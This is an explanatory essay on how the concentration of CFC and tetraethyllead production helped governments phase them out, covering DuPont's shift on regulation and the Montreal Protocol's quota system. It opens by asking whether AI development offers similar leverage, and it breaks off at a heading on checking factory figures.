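# How concentrated production helped end CFCs and leaded gasoline, and whether AI offers the same leverage

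## CFCs, tetraethyllead and what concentrated production means

Hundreds of millions of people used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and tetraethyllead (TEL) during the twentieth century, and governments have since removed both chemicals from nearly every market. The American engineer Thomas Midgley Jr. played a major part in developing both. Very few factories produced them, and a common explanation for the success of the phase-outs is that governments can end a practice spread over millions of households far more easily if they only have to deal with a handful of companies. This explanation has drawn new interest because a small number of companies also develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and make the chips used to train them. Whether it holds for the two chemicals, and whether it applies to AI, depends on exactly what having so few producers made possible.

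### The two chemicals and their harms

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, they react with almost nothing, and several of them evaporate at convenient temperatures. Manufacturers used CFC-12 as the coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners, CFC-11 to blow foam and CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. In many countries they also used CFCs as spray-can propellants. In a December 1987 proposal to limit CFCs, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that car air conditioners used about a quarter of all CFCs (Federal Register, 1987).

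CFCs are very stable, which made them safe to use in a kitchen but also allowed them to damage the ozone layer. Some of them last more than 120 years in the air, long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so it can break up one ozone molecule after another without being used up. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, and the EPA estimated that each 1 percent of ozone lost would raise cases of the common, nonmelanoma skin cancers by 4.8 to 7.6 percent. Its middle projection, with no further limits on CFCs, was that the world would lose about 40 percent of its ozone by 2075. That figure depended heavily on the assumed growth in CFC use, but even the low-growth case projected a loss of 7 percent.

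Tetraethyllead (TEL) is a liquid lead compound that stops engine knock, which occurs when gasoline under high pressure in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment. Knock wastes power and can damage the engine. A small dose of TEL raises the fuel's octane rating, a measure of its resistance to knock. From the 1920s on, refiners bought TEL and blended it into gasoline, so every motorist who filled up with leaded fuel used it, often without choosing to.

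The lead left through the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust. Lead harms children's developing brains even at low doses and raises blood pressure in adults. Blood lead levels fell as countries gave up leaded gasoline. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean other pollutants out of car exhaust, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel.

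### Where the supply chain narrows

The EPA counted the American companies at each stage of the trade in CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers). The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Limited* describes the late TEL market well. The commission, the US competition authority, issued this complaint in December 1999 when Octel, a British maker of TEL, agreed to buy a rival.

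| Stage | CFCs and halons, United States, 1986–87 | TEL, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Carbon tetrachloride, perchloroethylene, chloroform, hydrofluoric acid and others | Lead, sodium, ethyl chloride |
| Makers | Seven companies | Three companies in the world |
| Traders | Fewer than 20 importers and exporters | Three distributors in the United States |
| Companies that put it into a product | About 10,000 direct buyers, with many thousands of small firms among the users | Refiners and fuel blenders |
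| Final users | Owners of refrigerators, cars, foam furniture and electronics | Drivers in countries that still sold leaded gasoline; in the United States, pilots of piston-engine aircraft and racing drivers |

Both chains are narrowest at the maker. They widen again towards the raw materials, because most of those have other buyers: perchloroethylene is also a dry-cleaning fluid, and lead goes into batteries. A limit placed that far up would hit trades that have nothing to do with ozone or gasoline. (Carbon tetrachloride was a partial exception, since most of it went into making CFCs.)

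Governments have to choose which stage of a supply chain a legal duty falls on, known as the point of regulation. In its Federal Register notice, the EPA considered several options for CFCs. It could issue rights to the roughly 10,000 direct buyers, or write separate rules for foam, solvents, refrigeration and other uses. It preferred to give tradable quotas to makers and importers, "probably no more than 15 to 20" firms, largely because that was much less work.

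The EPA had another reason besides paperwork to cap production. Banning particular uses leaves the others free to grow. In 1978 U.S. agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans, which cut that use by about 95 percent, but by 1987 growth in other uses had pushed total production above its pre-1974 level. A production cap covers every use, including uses that regulators haven't anticipated.

Still, even when only a few companies operate at one stage of a supply chain, regulators may place the duty on another stage. The American limits on lead in gasoline applied to refiners, one step down the chain from the few companies that made the additive.

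### Measuring producer concentration

Producer concentration is the degree to which a few companies make most of a product, whatever the number of its users. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring the shares makes the large firms count for most of the result.

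The Federal Trade Commission called the world market for lead antiknock compounds "highly concentrated" on this measure. Its complaint did not include a score, but the figures in it allow a close estimate. Octel made about 80 percent of the world's supply, which contributes 6,400. The other two makers shared the remaining 20 percent, so the total is between 6,600, if they split it evenly, and just under 6,800, if one of them made nearly all of it.

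The commission worried that buyers would pay more once two of the three sellers had merged. For someone trying to end the sale of lead, the same figure would be good news, but the HHI is only a rough guide to how hard a product is to control. Suppose one company has 60 percent of a market and ten others have 4 percent each. The HHI is 3,760, almost the same as in the three-firm example, but inspectors now have eleven companies to watch, and any of the small ones might expand if the large one closed. The score also depends on how one defines the market. The seven American makers of CFCs and halons were all the producers the EPA had to regulate, but production in other countries also damaged the ozone layer.

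### Five conditions for control at the factory

More exactly, a government can end the harm from a product with millions of users by controlling its makers if all five of these conditions hold: it can identify the makers, it can measure their output, the law can reach them, new makers cannot quickly replace them, and stopping production stops the harm.

Officials cannot license, inspect or fine a maker they cannot find. Home distillers are hard to find because anyone with sugar, yeast and a simple still can make spirits, and no register lists who does. Firms in the CFC trade were far easier to find, but the EPA still demanded production and trade data through a public rule because letters to the firms it knew about might have missed others.

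A limit in tonnes means little unless someone can count the tonnes. For CFCs, the EPA leaned towards requiring daily records of the raw materials each plant bought and used, and continuous records of temperature and pressure in the reactor. Inspectors could use these records to estimate a plant's production and compare the estimate with its reported output and sales. Measurement can still fail when officials know where to look. The greenhouse gas HFC-23 is mainly an unwanted by-product of factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22, yet the emissions that countries report do not match the amounts that scientists find in the air. The gap remained in November 2026, when the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, asked for more scientific work on it, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

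US law alone could not reach enough of the world's CFC production to protect the ozone layer. In one model run in the EPA's Federal Register notice, the United States halved its CFC use, no other country followed, and the world still lost 20.4 percent of its ozone by 2075. If most other countries made the same cut, the loss was 3.2 percent. American regulators could find and measure every domestic plant and still leave most of the problem unsolved, which is why the phase-out needed a treaty. A factory is also effectively beyond the law's reach if officials in its country ignore violations, even if the law bans what it does.

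If new makers appear as fast as old ones close, a regulator gains only a little time. Napster, the music-sharing service, was a single company within easy reach of American courts. It shut down its network in 2001 to comply with a court order, but its users soon moved to other services.

TEL was much harder to replace. The Federal Trade Commission listed what would deter a new producer: the time and money needed to build a plant, environmental rules for factories that handle lead, the eventual cost of cleaning up the site, and falling demand around the world. Demand was falling in large part because governments were already phasing out leaded gasoline, so the list is good evidence that few companies would enter a shrinking market in 1999, but weaker evidence about the decades when the market was growing.

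The remaining condition is that stopping production stops the harm. Asbestos doesn't meet it, because the mineral stays in walls and roofs for decades after a country bans it, and builders who drill into old ceilings can still be exposed. Leaded gasoline comes closer, because drivers burn a tank of fuel within weeks, although the lead already in roadside soil remains there.

CFCs fall somewhere between. Old equipment still leaks them, and the gas that has already escaped persists. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole, and that Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 values around 2066. Progress is hard to see from one year to the next. The 2026 hole was the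 seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed to unusual weather. A NASA scientist estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Closing the factories stopped additions to the stock of CFCs, but the damage already under way will take most of a century to subside.

Having few makers helps with some of the five conditions more than others. It makes companies easier to find and their output easier to count. It helps the law reach them only if they are based in countries willing to act. Markets with few makers are often hard to enter, since barriers to newcomers are one reason a market has few firms, but a market can also have few firms because it is young or because one firm is briefly ahead. The number of makers has no bearing on whether the harm stops when production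 stops.

### What the makers want

The argument so far has been about enforcement, meaning whether a government can end a product once it has decided to. Concentration may also affect whether the government makes that decision. A few large makers may come to want a ban, or they may be better able to block one, in both cases because each has a lot at stake and a handful of companies can organise more easily than thousands of users.

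A manufacturer has two obvious reasons to accept limits on its own product. It may have a substitute to sell, and the limits may raise its profits. The EPA recognized the second possibility in its Federal Register notice. A quota would make CFCs scarce and raise their price, and if the EPA gave quotas away for free, the extra money would go mainly to the chemical manufacturers. The agency estimated this windfall at $2.0 billion to $5.7 billion between 1989 and 2000. In its four scenarios, that was 1.7 to 3.1 times the real cost to society of cutting back. It considered auctions and fees that would have sent the money to the Treasury instead.

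The same windfall could also slow the move away from CFCs. The EPA feared that makers earning well from scarce CFCs might put off introducing less profitable substitutes. A company with no substitute to sell also has a strong reason to defend the old product. The toxicologist Robert Kehoe, working on behalf of the lead industry, was for decades the most influential medical defender of TEL. An industry with a few large companies can pay for that kind of defence more easily than one with thousands of small ones.

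Both claims start from the fact that only a few companies made the product, but a case that supports one may do little to support the other. If the largest makers had already decided to leave a business, its quick end is weak evidence that the government could have forced them out. When a product with few makers still took decades to disappear, the delay may have come from difficult politics, and enforcement may have been simple all along. The cases that follow test both claims, and they range from manufacturers that came to support limits on their own chemicals to a last producer that bribed officials to keep selling.

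## DuPont and the other CFC makers, 1974 to 1990

For twelve years after scientists first linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont, the largest maker, argued that regulators should wait for better evidence. In September 1986 it asked governments for a worldwide limit. They adopted the Montreal Protocol a year later, and in March 1988 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Writers on the ozone treaty disagree about why DuPont changed its position, and its reasons matter for judging how much the small number of CFC makers helped bring about the treaty.

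### The makers

By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*. Its share was much smaller abroad because CFCs cost a lot to ship for what they sold for, so companies built plants near their large markets. Most of the big industrial countries had makers of their own. Nineteen companies reported their output to the industry's survey for 1980:

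| Home country | Reporting companies |
|---|---|
| United States | DuPont, Allied Chemical, Pennwalt, Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical, Essex Chemical |
| Japan | Asahi Glass, Daikin, Mitsui Fluorochemicals, Showa Denko |
| West Germany | Hoechst, Kali-Chemie |
| Britain | Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), ISC Chemicals |
| France | Ugine Kuhlmann, Chloé Chimie |
| Italy | Montedison |
| Netherlands | Akzo Chemie |
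| Australia | Australian Fluorine Chemical |
| Canada | Du Pont Canada |

Several CFC makers had subsidiaries or joint ventures in other countries. DuPont had them in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. A sixth American maker, Union Carbide, left the business in 1977. Because production was regional, each government had only a few local companies to deal with, but it also had reason to protect them.

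### How the makers counted their output

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the makers' trade group, surveyed CFC producers by questionnaire, and an accounting firm added up the answers. The association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) covers the two most common CFCs back to 1931. The reporting companies' output peaked at about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 and had fallen to about 640,000 tonnes by 1980.

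The accountants said they had not tried to verify the returns. They combined the companies' own estimates of probable error by taking the square root of the sum of the squares, which gave an error of little more than 1 percent on the companies' total production since 1931. This method assumes that the companies' errors were independent, so it would miss a bias they all shared, such as underreporting production to look smaller.

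The association had to guess production in the countries outside the survey, mainly the Soviet Union and its allies. In the 1980 edition it averaged the guesses of the reporting companies. A year later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) used a formula instead. Published Soviet figures showed growth of 18 percent a year from 1968 to 1975, so the association assumed the same rate for all other years. It put Eastern Europe at 15 percent of the Soviet figure and China at zero. The new method cut the estimate of these countries' total CFC-11 production through 1980 by nearly half and raised the CFC-12 estimate by nearly half. On the revised figures, they accounted for about a seventh of world output of the two gases in 1980.

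Even so, the small number of companies made output easy to count, and nineteen questionnaires had captured most of the world's production. Governments used the results too, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) printed the association's figures in its ozone bulletin. But the companies could also decide how much outsiders saw. They reported in confidence, and the association published only totals. When Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) examined whether makers had raised their output ahead of the treaty, in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, they could separate the United States from the rest of the world but could not break the figures down further.

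### From the 1975 pledge to the phase-out

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs would destroy ozone. DuPont replied a year later with an advertisement that filled most of a page in the *New York Times*. In *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, Lubkin quoted its central promise that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard through ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." The company added that no experimental evidence of such a loss existed, and that three more years of research would do no significant harm. It did not say how much evidence it would require, so it could decide for itself when the promise applied.

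DuPont and the other makers jointly paid for academic research, committing a little over $1 million by the end of 1975. Meanwhile DuPont lobbied Congress and the agencies for a delay of two or three years. It warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

DuPont's customers began abandoning CFC propellants before the federal ban of 1978. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give them up, and other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Millions of Americans voluntarily stopped using the sprays, according to NRDC, the environmental group that petitioned for the ban. Plants built to fill spray cans had excess capacity, and American CFC makers could not raise their prices, which stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. European makers kept selling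 propellants because their governments rejected a ban. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American makers lost about 20 percent of the global market.

The company also spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s (Falkner, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Its chemists found several, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped to organise makers and users into a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Users had good reason to join, because a cap could take up to twelve times as much money from them and their customers as it cost the economy as a whole, as Palmer and Quinn calculated in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (1981).

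The pressure then eased because reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add new rules. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in the spring of 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the atmospheric science in light of rising production. The makers' survey had shown early on that the growth was coming from closed-cell foam, which traps the gas in sealed bubbles. Between 1976 and 1981 sales of the two main CFCs for this foam doubled, while their sales for aerosols fell by almost half. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth led to significant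 ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

DuPont let the Alliance announce its own change of position first. Then, on 26 September 1986, the head of its CFC division, Joseph Glas, circulated a statement in which DuPont supported a protocol to limit emissions worldwide. He still saw "no immediate hazard" at current levels, but argued that science could not yet specify a safe rate of growth and that it would be prudent to limit emissions until it could. He wrote that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years, but only with incentives that neither the market nor regulators had so far provided.

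DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut in 1987 but resisted going further. It would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a campaigners' paper hostile to the company, preserves the text. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont all but end production. Senior managers accepted within a week, and the company issued its new policy on 24 March.

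Other makers followed at different speeds. By August, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal (the former Allied Chemical) had also announced that they would leave the business, without giving a date, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and in April 1989 set a target of 1995. CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of its turnover, so it had little to lose. In June 1990, in London, the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

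### Profit as an explanation

Maxwell and Briscoe believe DuPont backed regulation largely because it expected to make more money from the substitutes. By the 1980s, CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little, and large customers demanded steep discounts. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. They also required difficult chemistry and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep many competitors out. DuPont expected its research to give it a lead over the rest.

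None of this could happen while CFCs remained on sale, because no refrigerator manufacturer would pay five times as much for a coolant if its rivals could still buy the cheap one. Once the law banned CFCs for everyone, the extra cost would hardly matter, because the coolant made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Even a freeze on production would help, since a manufacturer that planned to grow could no longer count on getting enough CFCs. *Du Pont* quotes Glas as saying that, with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and regulators about to abolish 70 percent of that, there was "a tremendous market potential".

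The timing is a problem for this explanation. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned poor profits since the late 1970s. DuPont published its findings on alternatives in 1980 and already knew that customers would not switch to more expensive chemicals unless they had to. Yet when the EPA proposed that year to make them switch, the company helped organise the opposition. Profit can explain why DuPont could accept limits, but something else must have changed between 1980 and 1986.

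The plan was also riskier than it looks in hindsight. In March 1988, HFC-134a, the company's main hope for refrigeration, still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Steed told the newspaper that another promising compound, a solvent for the electronics industry, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

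### Science, American law and patents

DuPont said it followed the science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, makes a broader version of this argument, crediting an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials in several countries. In his account, they gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. By winning over the United States and DuPont, they changed the situation facing every other government and company. Such a network could also influence a company from within, as McFarland both sat on the panel and advised DuPont's managers.

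The events of March 1988 fit this explanation well. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the managers had already made up their minds in 1986 and that the panel only made them act sooner. An ICI manager also played down the announcement at the time, on the grounds that CFCs were clearly going to go eventually. Heckert's letter makes this hard to accept in full. A company that had privately decided to leave the business might still want to leave slowly, but Heckert, DuPont's chairman, had just told senators that deep cuts were unnecessary. Still, as Falkner points out, the panel's findings did not force anyone to choose a phase-out. Most CFC users had access to the same report and kept defending the Montreal limits.

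The threat of American law helps explain why DuPont wanted a treaty in particular. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had required the EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer, as an article from the Cato Institute noted in 1981. By 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the Alliance concluded that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected EPA rules too. The first item in its *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) was whether enough countries would sign for the protocol to take effect within the time expected for EPA regulation.

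A US-only law would have repeated what happened in 1978, when American makers lost sales and European ones kept theirs. A treaty would also bind ICI and the French maker Atochem. DuPont made its support conditional on assurances from American officials that the text would give European makers no advantage. The Europeans feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they accepted a limit only if it left room for some growth.

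Auffhammer and colleagues found signs of the same split in the production figures. They estimated how far each side raised its output when the other side produced one more tonne, allowing for oil prices and economic growth:

| Period | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 tonnes | 1.06 tonnes |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 tonnes | 1.69 tonnes |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 tonnes | 1.78 tonnes |

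They conclude that makers outside the United States expected the treaty and raised production so that a higher starting level would soften later cuts, and that this strategy added about 200,000 tonnes to world output. The table supports this only weakly. Nearly all of the change had happened by 1982, before negotiations on binding limits began, and the American aerosol ban explains it better. The 200,000 tonnes are measured against the years before 1975, so they include the effect of that ban. The last period also has only five years of data.

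Patents are the weakest explanation for DuPont's change of position. Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs, and a phase-out let companies sell newer and more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. CFC-12 dates from 1928, so the original patents had run out decades before the company changed its position in 1986. The lack of patent protection may be one reason CFCs earned so little, but it can't explain why DuPont changed its position when it did.

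The dates best fit a combination of causes. The ozone hole and the threat of American rules made some limit on CFCs likely, the prospect of selling substitutes made an international limit attractive to DuPont, and the 1988 findings moved the company from supporting a limit to supporting a phase-out.

### Customers who did not buy the substitutes

DuPont expected demand to shrink but thought the remaining customers would pay more. It misjudged the electronics industry, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Chemical companies had warned that CFC-113 would be far harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents. Then in 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced a cleaner made from natural materials. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards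 needed no cleaning. "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace," the environmental manager of one electronics firm said. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

The chemical companies were right that no similar compound could easily replace CFC-113, but they had not considered that their customers might do without one.

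European aerosol companies did much the same. The chemical makers offered them HCFC-22, one of the HCFCs, which are closely related to CFCs but do less damage to ozone. The aerosol companies chose hydrocarbons instead, which cost more to install but less to buy. Sales went largely as the chemical makers had planned only in refrigeration and air conditioning, where manufacturers had worked closely with them for years. Those manufacturers waited for substitutes and mostly bought HCFCs and the chlorine-free HFCs, although both are greenhouse gases.

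In 1990, Congress further upset the plan by taxing the windfall from scarce CFCs and limiting HCFCs, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22. DuPont had argued that the transition depended on HCFCs.

These setbacks do not disprove the profit explanation, which rests on what managers expected in 1986. But they show a problem for regulators who deal with only a few makers, because those makers are also the main source of advice about what is possible. Falkner calls this "technological power". The governments negotiating the treaty never seriously considered researching substitutes themselves, so they relied on the chemical industry to tell them how fast they could cut CFCs. In electronics, that advice was far too pessimistic.

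### What having few makers contributed to agreement

Much of the effect of DuPont's change of position came from its size. When the largest maker said that substitutes could be ready in five years, it became much harder to argue that limits were impractical. Other makers could have dismissed the same claim from a company with 2 percent of the market. DuPont also had close ties with its customers through the Alliance, a coalition of about 500 American makers and users that endorsed international limits in the same month.

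The makers could also share testing that none of them wanted to duplicate. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen of them from around the world set up joint programs to study the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes, though they competed over everything else. DuPont alone spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which made sense only for a company that could expect a large share of the new market.

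But the industry was just as concentrated in 1975 and 1980, when the same companies used their shared research fund, trade association and ties with customers to hold off regulation. Because there were so few makers, their position carried great weight, and for most of this period they opposed limits. This changed when DuPont's interests diverged from those of its European rivals. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". If a single company had made all the world's CFCs, environmentalists would have had no other maker to work with, and that company might well have held out longer.

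By 1990 the leading makers had agreed to give up CFCs, so there was no direct test of whether governments could have forced them to. The closest tests were the measures that the United States adopted against DuPont's wishes or interests: the aerosol ban of 1978, and the tax and the HCFC limits of 1990. DuPont lost each time, even though it was rich, well connected and at the centre of its industry.

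## How the Montreal Protocol and the United States limited CFCs at the factory

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 capped the total amount of CFCs each country could make and consume. It did not limit particular uses, and each government could decide how to stay within its caps. The United States gave quotas to the companies that made or imported the chemicals, so nobody who blew foam or repaired refrigerators had to apply for anything. Having few makers saved the regulator a great deal of work, but it also created problems for the makers' customers, which the government spent several years trying to remedy.

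### Two limits for each country

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. To add them together, it weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 and CFC-12 count as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8 and halon 1301 as 10. The weighted total is the "calculated level":

calculated level = sum of (kilograms of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

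A country can change its mix of CFCs as long as the total stays within the limit. If it makes 10 fewer tonnes of CFC-113, for example, it can make 8 more tonnes of CFC-12. CFCs and halons have separate limits, so a country cannot make more of one by making less of the other.

Consumption has a special meaning in the treaty:

consumption = production + imports − exports

EPA gave an example in its Federal Register notice of December 1987. If the United States made 100 units in 1986, imported 10 and exported 5, it consumed 105. Once the treaty froze production and consumption at those levels, American factories could make no more than 100 units, so the country would have to import the other 5 to consume 105. If it had instead imported 5 units and exported 10, its consumption would have been 95. Its factories could still make 100 units, but only if at least 5 of them were exported.

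Both limits are needed because a country without factories could import as much as it liked under a production limit alone, and a country could keep building factories for export under a consumption limit alone. When one member of the treaty sells to another, the seller subtracts the shipment from its consumption and the buyer adds it, so the chemical is counted only once.

The Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989 and required cuts to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. It also froze halons from 1992. The negotiators chose 1986 as the base year because a later one would have rewarded countries for raising output during the talks.

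Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each step by ten years. To supply them, makers elsewhere could exceed their production limits by 10 percent of their 1986 output, or 15 percent after the last cut. EPA believed the main purpose of this margin was to discourage new plants. A developing country that could buy CFCs from existing factories had less reason to build its own.

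The treaty counts only chemicals in bulk, so a refrigerator containing CFC-12 adds nothing to the consumption of the country that imports it. Customs officers therefore do not have to estimate the gas in every appliance. The CFCs inside are counted only if the country that made them has joined the treaty and included them in its own total.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have made CFCs without limit and sold them to everyone else. The treaty therefore required its members to ban bulk imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect. Within three years they had to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, so that they could ban those imports too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict imports of goods made with CFCs but not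 containing them, such as electronics.

Other clauses aimed to limit new factories in countries that had not joined the protocol. Parties had to discourage exports of CFC technology to those countries, and could not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports that would help them produce the chemicals.

From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption. In EPA's first example, if the 5 exported units went to a non-party, American consumption would be 110 instead of 105, so every tonne sold outside the treaty would leave less for customers at home. In 1990 the parties agreed to ban these exports altogether, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992). They also began to define membership chemical by chemical, so a country that accepted the limits on CFCs but not the new ones on carbon tetrachloride could no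 longer trade carbon tetrachloride with the other parties.

The treaty's trade ban exempted non-parties that obeyed its limits and reported their figures. By July 1992 the treaty had 81 parties, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the world's consumption of CFCs and halons. A manufacturer in a country that neither joined nor complied could then sell to less than a tenth of the world market. The ban gave countries a strong reason to join, but membership figures alone don't show how many joined because of it rather than because of the later deadlines and financial help offered to developing countries.

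### Why EPA chose makers and importers

EPA had to act by August 1988 under a settlement with the environmental group NRDC, which had sued to make it regulate CFCs. Even so, EPA proposed that the American limits apply only if the treaty took effect. It worried that if the United States went ahead alone, other countries would leave the cuts to the Americans. EPA's model also projected little benefit from going further than the treaty. If the United States cut its CFC use by 80 percent instead of 50, the expected ozone loss in 2075 fell only from 1.3 to 1.2 percent.

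The agency's usual method was to set technical requirements for each industry. Every plant would have had to write a compliance plan, submit test results and wait for EPA to review them. The alternative was to limit or charge for the chemicals themselves and let prices do the rest. EPA had estimated the administrative costs to companies, and the commission's economists quoted the figures in the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988):

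| Method | At the start | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements for makers and users | $227 million | $122 million |
| Quotas, auctions or fees | $1.0–1.9 million | $1.0–23.6 million |

At the start, technical requirements would have cost more than a hundred times as much as quotas. Dealing with few companies accounts for only part of that difference, because reporting how many tonnes a plant has made is also less work than proving that its equipment meets a standard. But EPA attributed the high cost of technical requirements to the large number of plants involved. For the same reason, it gave the quotas to makers and importers instead of their thousands of customers. Fifteen companies received quotas: 13 for CFCs, three of which also had quotas for halons, and two for halons alone.

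The limit affected CFC users by making the chemicals scarcer and more expensive. Companies with cheap alternatives would switch first, and those without would pay more. EPA's analysts had compared more than 650 ways to cut CFC and halon use across 82 applications, but under a quota the agency did not have to choose among them.

Higher CFC prices might not lead every industry to switch at the same speed. CFCs made up a tiny part of the cost of a computer, so electronics firms could ignore a price rise that would hurt a maker of insulating foam. The more slowly electronics firms switched, the more the foam maker would have to pay for CFCs. EPA considered adding direct limits for slow industries. The Federal Trade Commission's economists opposed the idea because they expected each industry to lobby to escape the limits.

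### How the quota worked

EPA first needed to know how much CFC each company had made, imported or exported in 1986. It gave companies 30 days to report and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a day. Companies that failed to report could also lose their claim to a quota, which gave even importers unknown to EPA a good reason to come forward.

Under the Federal Register proposal, each maker would receive production rights equal to its 1986 output. Each importer would receive consumption rights equal to its 1986 imports. Makers needed consumption rights as well, and EPA reduced these to allow for exports:

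maker's consumption rights = its 1986 output × (US output − US exports) ÷ US output

EPA's first example has output of 100 and exports of 5, so the fraction is 0.95. A company that had made 40 of the 100 units would get 40 production rights and 38 consumption rights. The makers together would get 95 consumption rights and the importers 10, which adds up to the national limit of 105.

A company had to use up one production right and one consumption right for each kilogram it made, but only a consumption right for each kilogram it imported. Exporters needed no rights and could earn new consumption rights by proving that they had sent the chemical abroad. The company with 40 production rights and 38 consumption rights could therefore make 38 units, export 2 of them, receive 2 more consumption rights and make its last 2 units.

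EPA required proof that an export had arrived before giving credit for it. If it gave credit when a ship left port, a country could ship a large cargo on the last day of the year. The exporting country would subtract the cargo from its consumption that year, but the importing country would not add it until the next, so neither country would count it in the year it was shipped.

Companies could sell their rights, but a sale took effect only after EPA had checked that the seller had enough unused rights to cover it. Congress later required every trade to reduce the total, so EPA took an extra 1 percent from the seller. A company that sold rights to 100 kilograms gave up rights to 101. EPA also said the rights were "really privileges" that it could change by a new rule.

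Every kilogram over the limit was a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. EPA expected scarcity to raise the price of a kilogram by no more than $5.48, so the maximum fine was more than 4,000 times the extra profit from scarcity. The agency could also go to court to stop production, deduct the excess from a company's future quota, and seek criminal penalties against anyone who knowingly broke the rules. These measures would deter a company only if it expected EPA to detect the excess.

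### Checking the factories' figures

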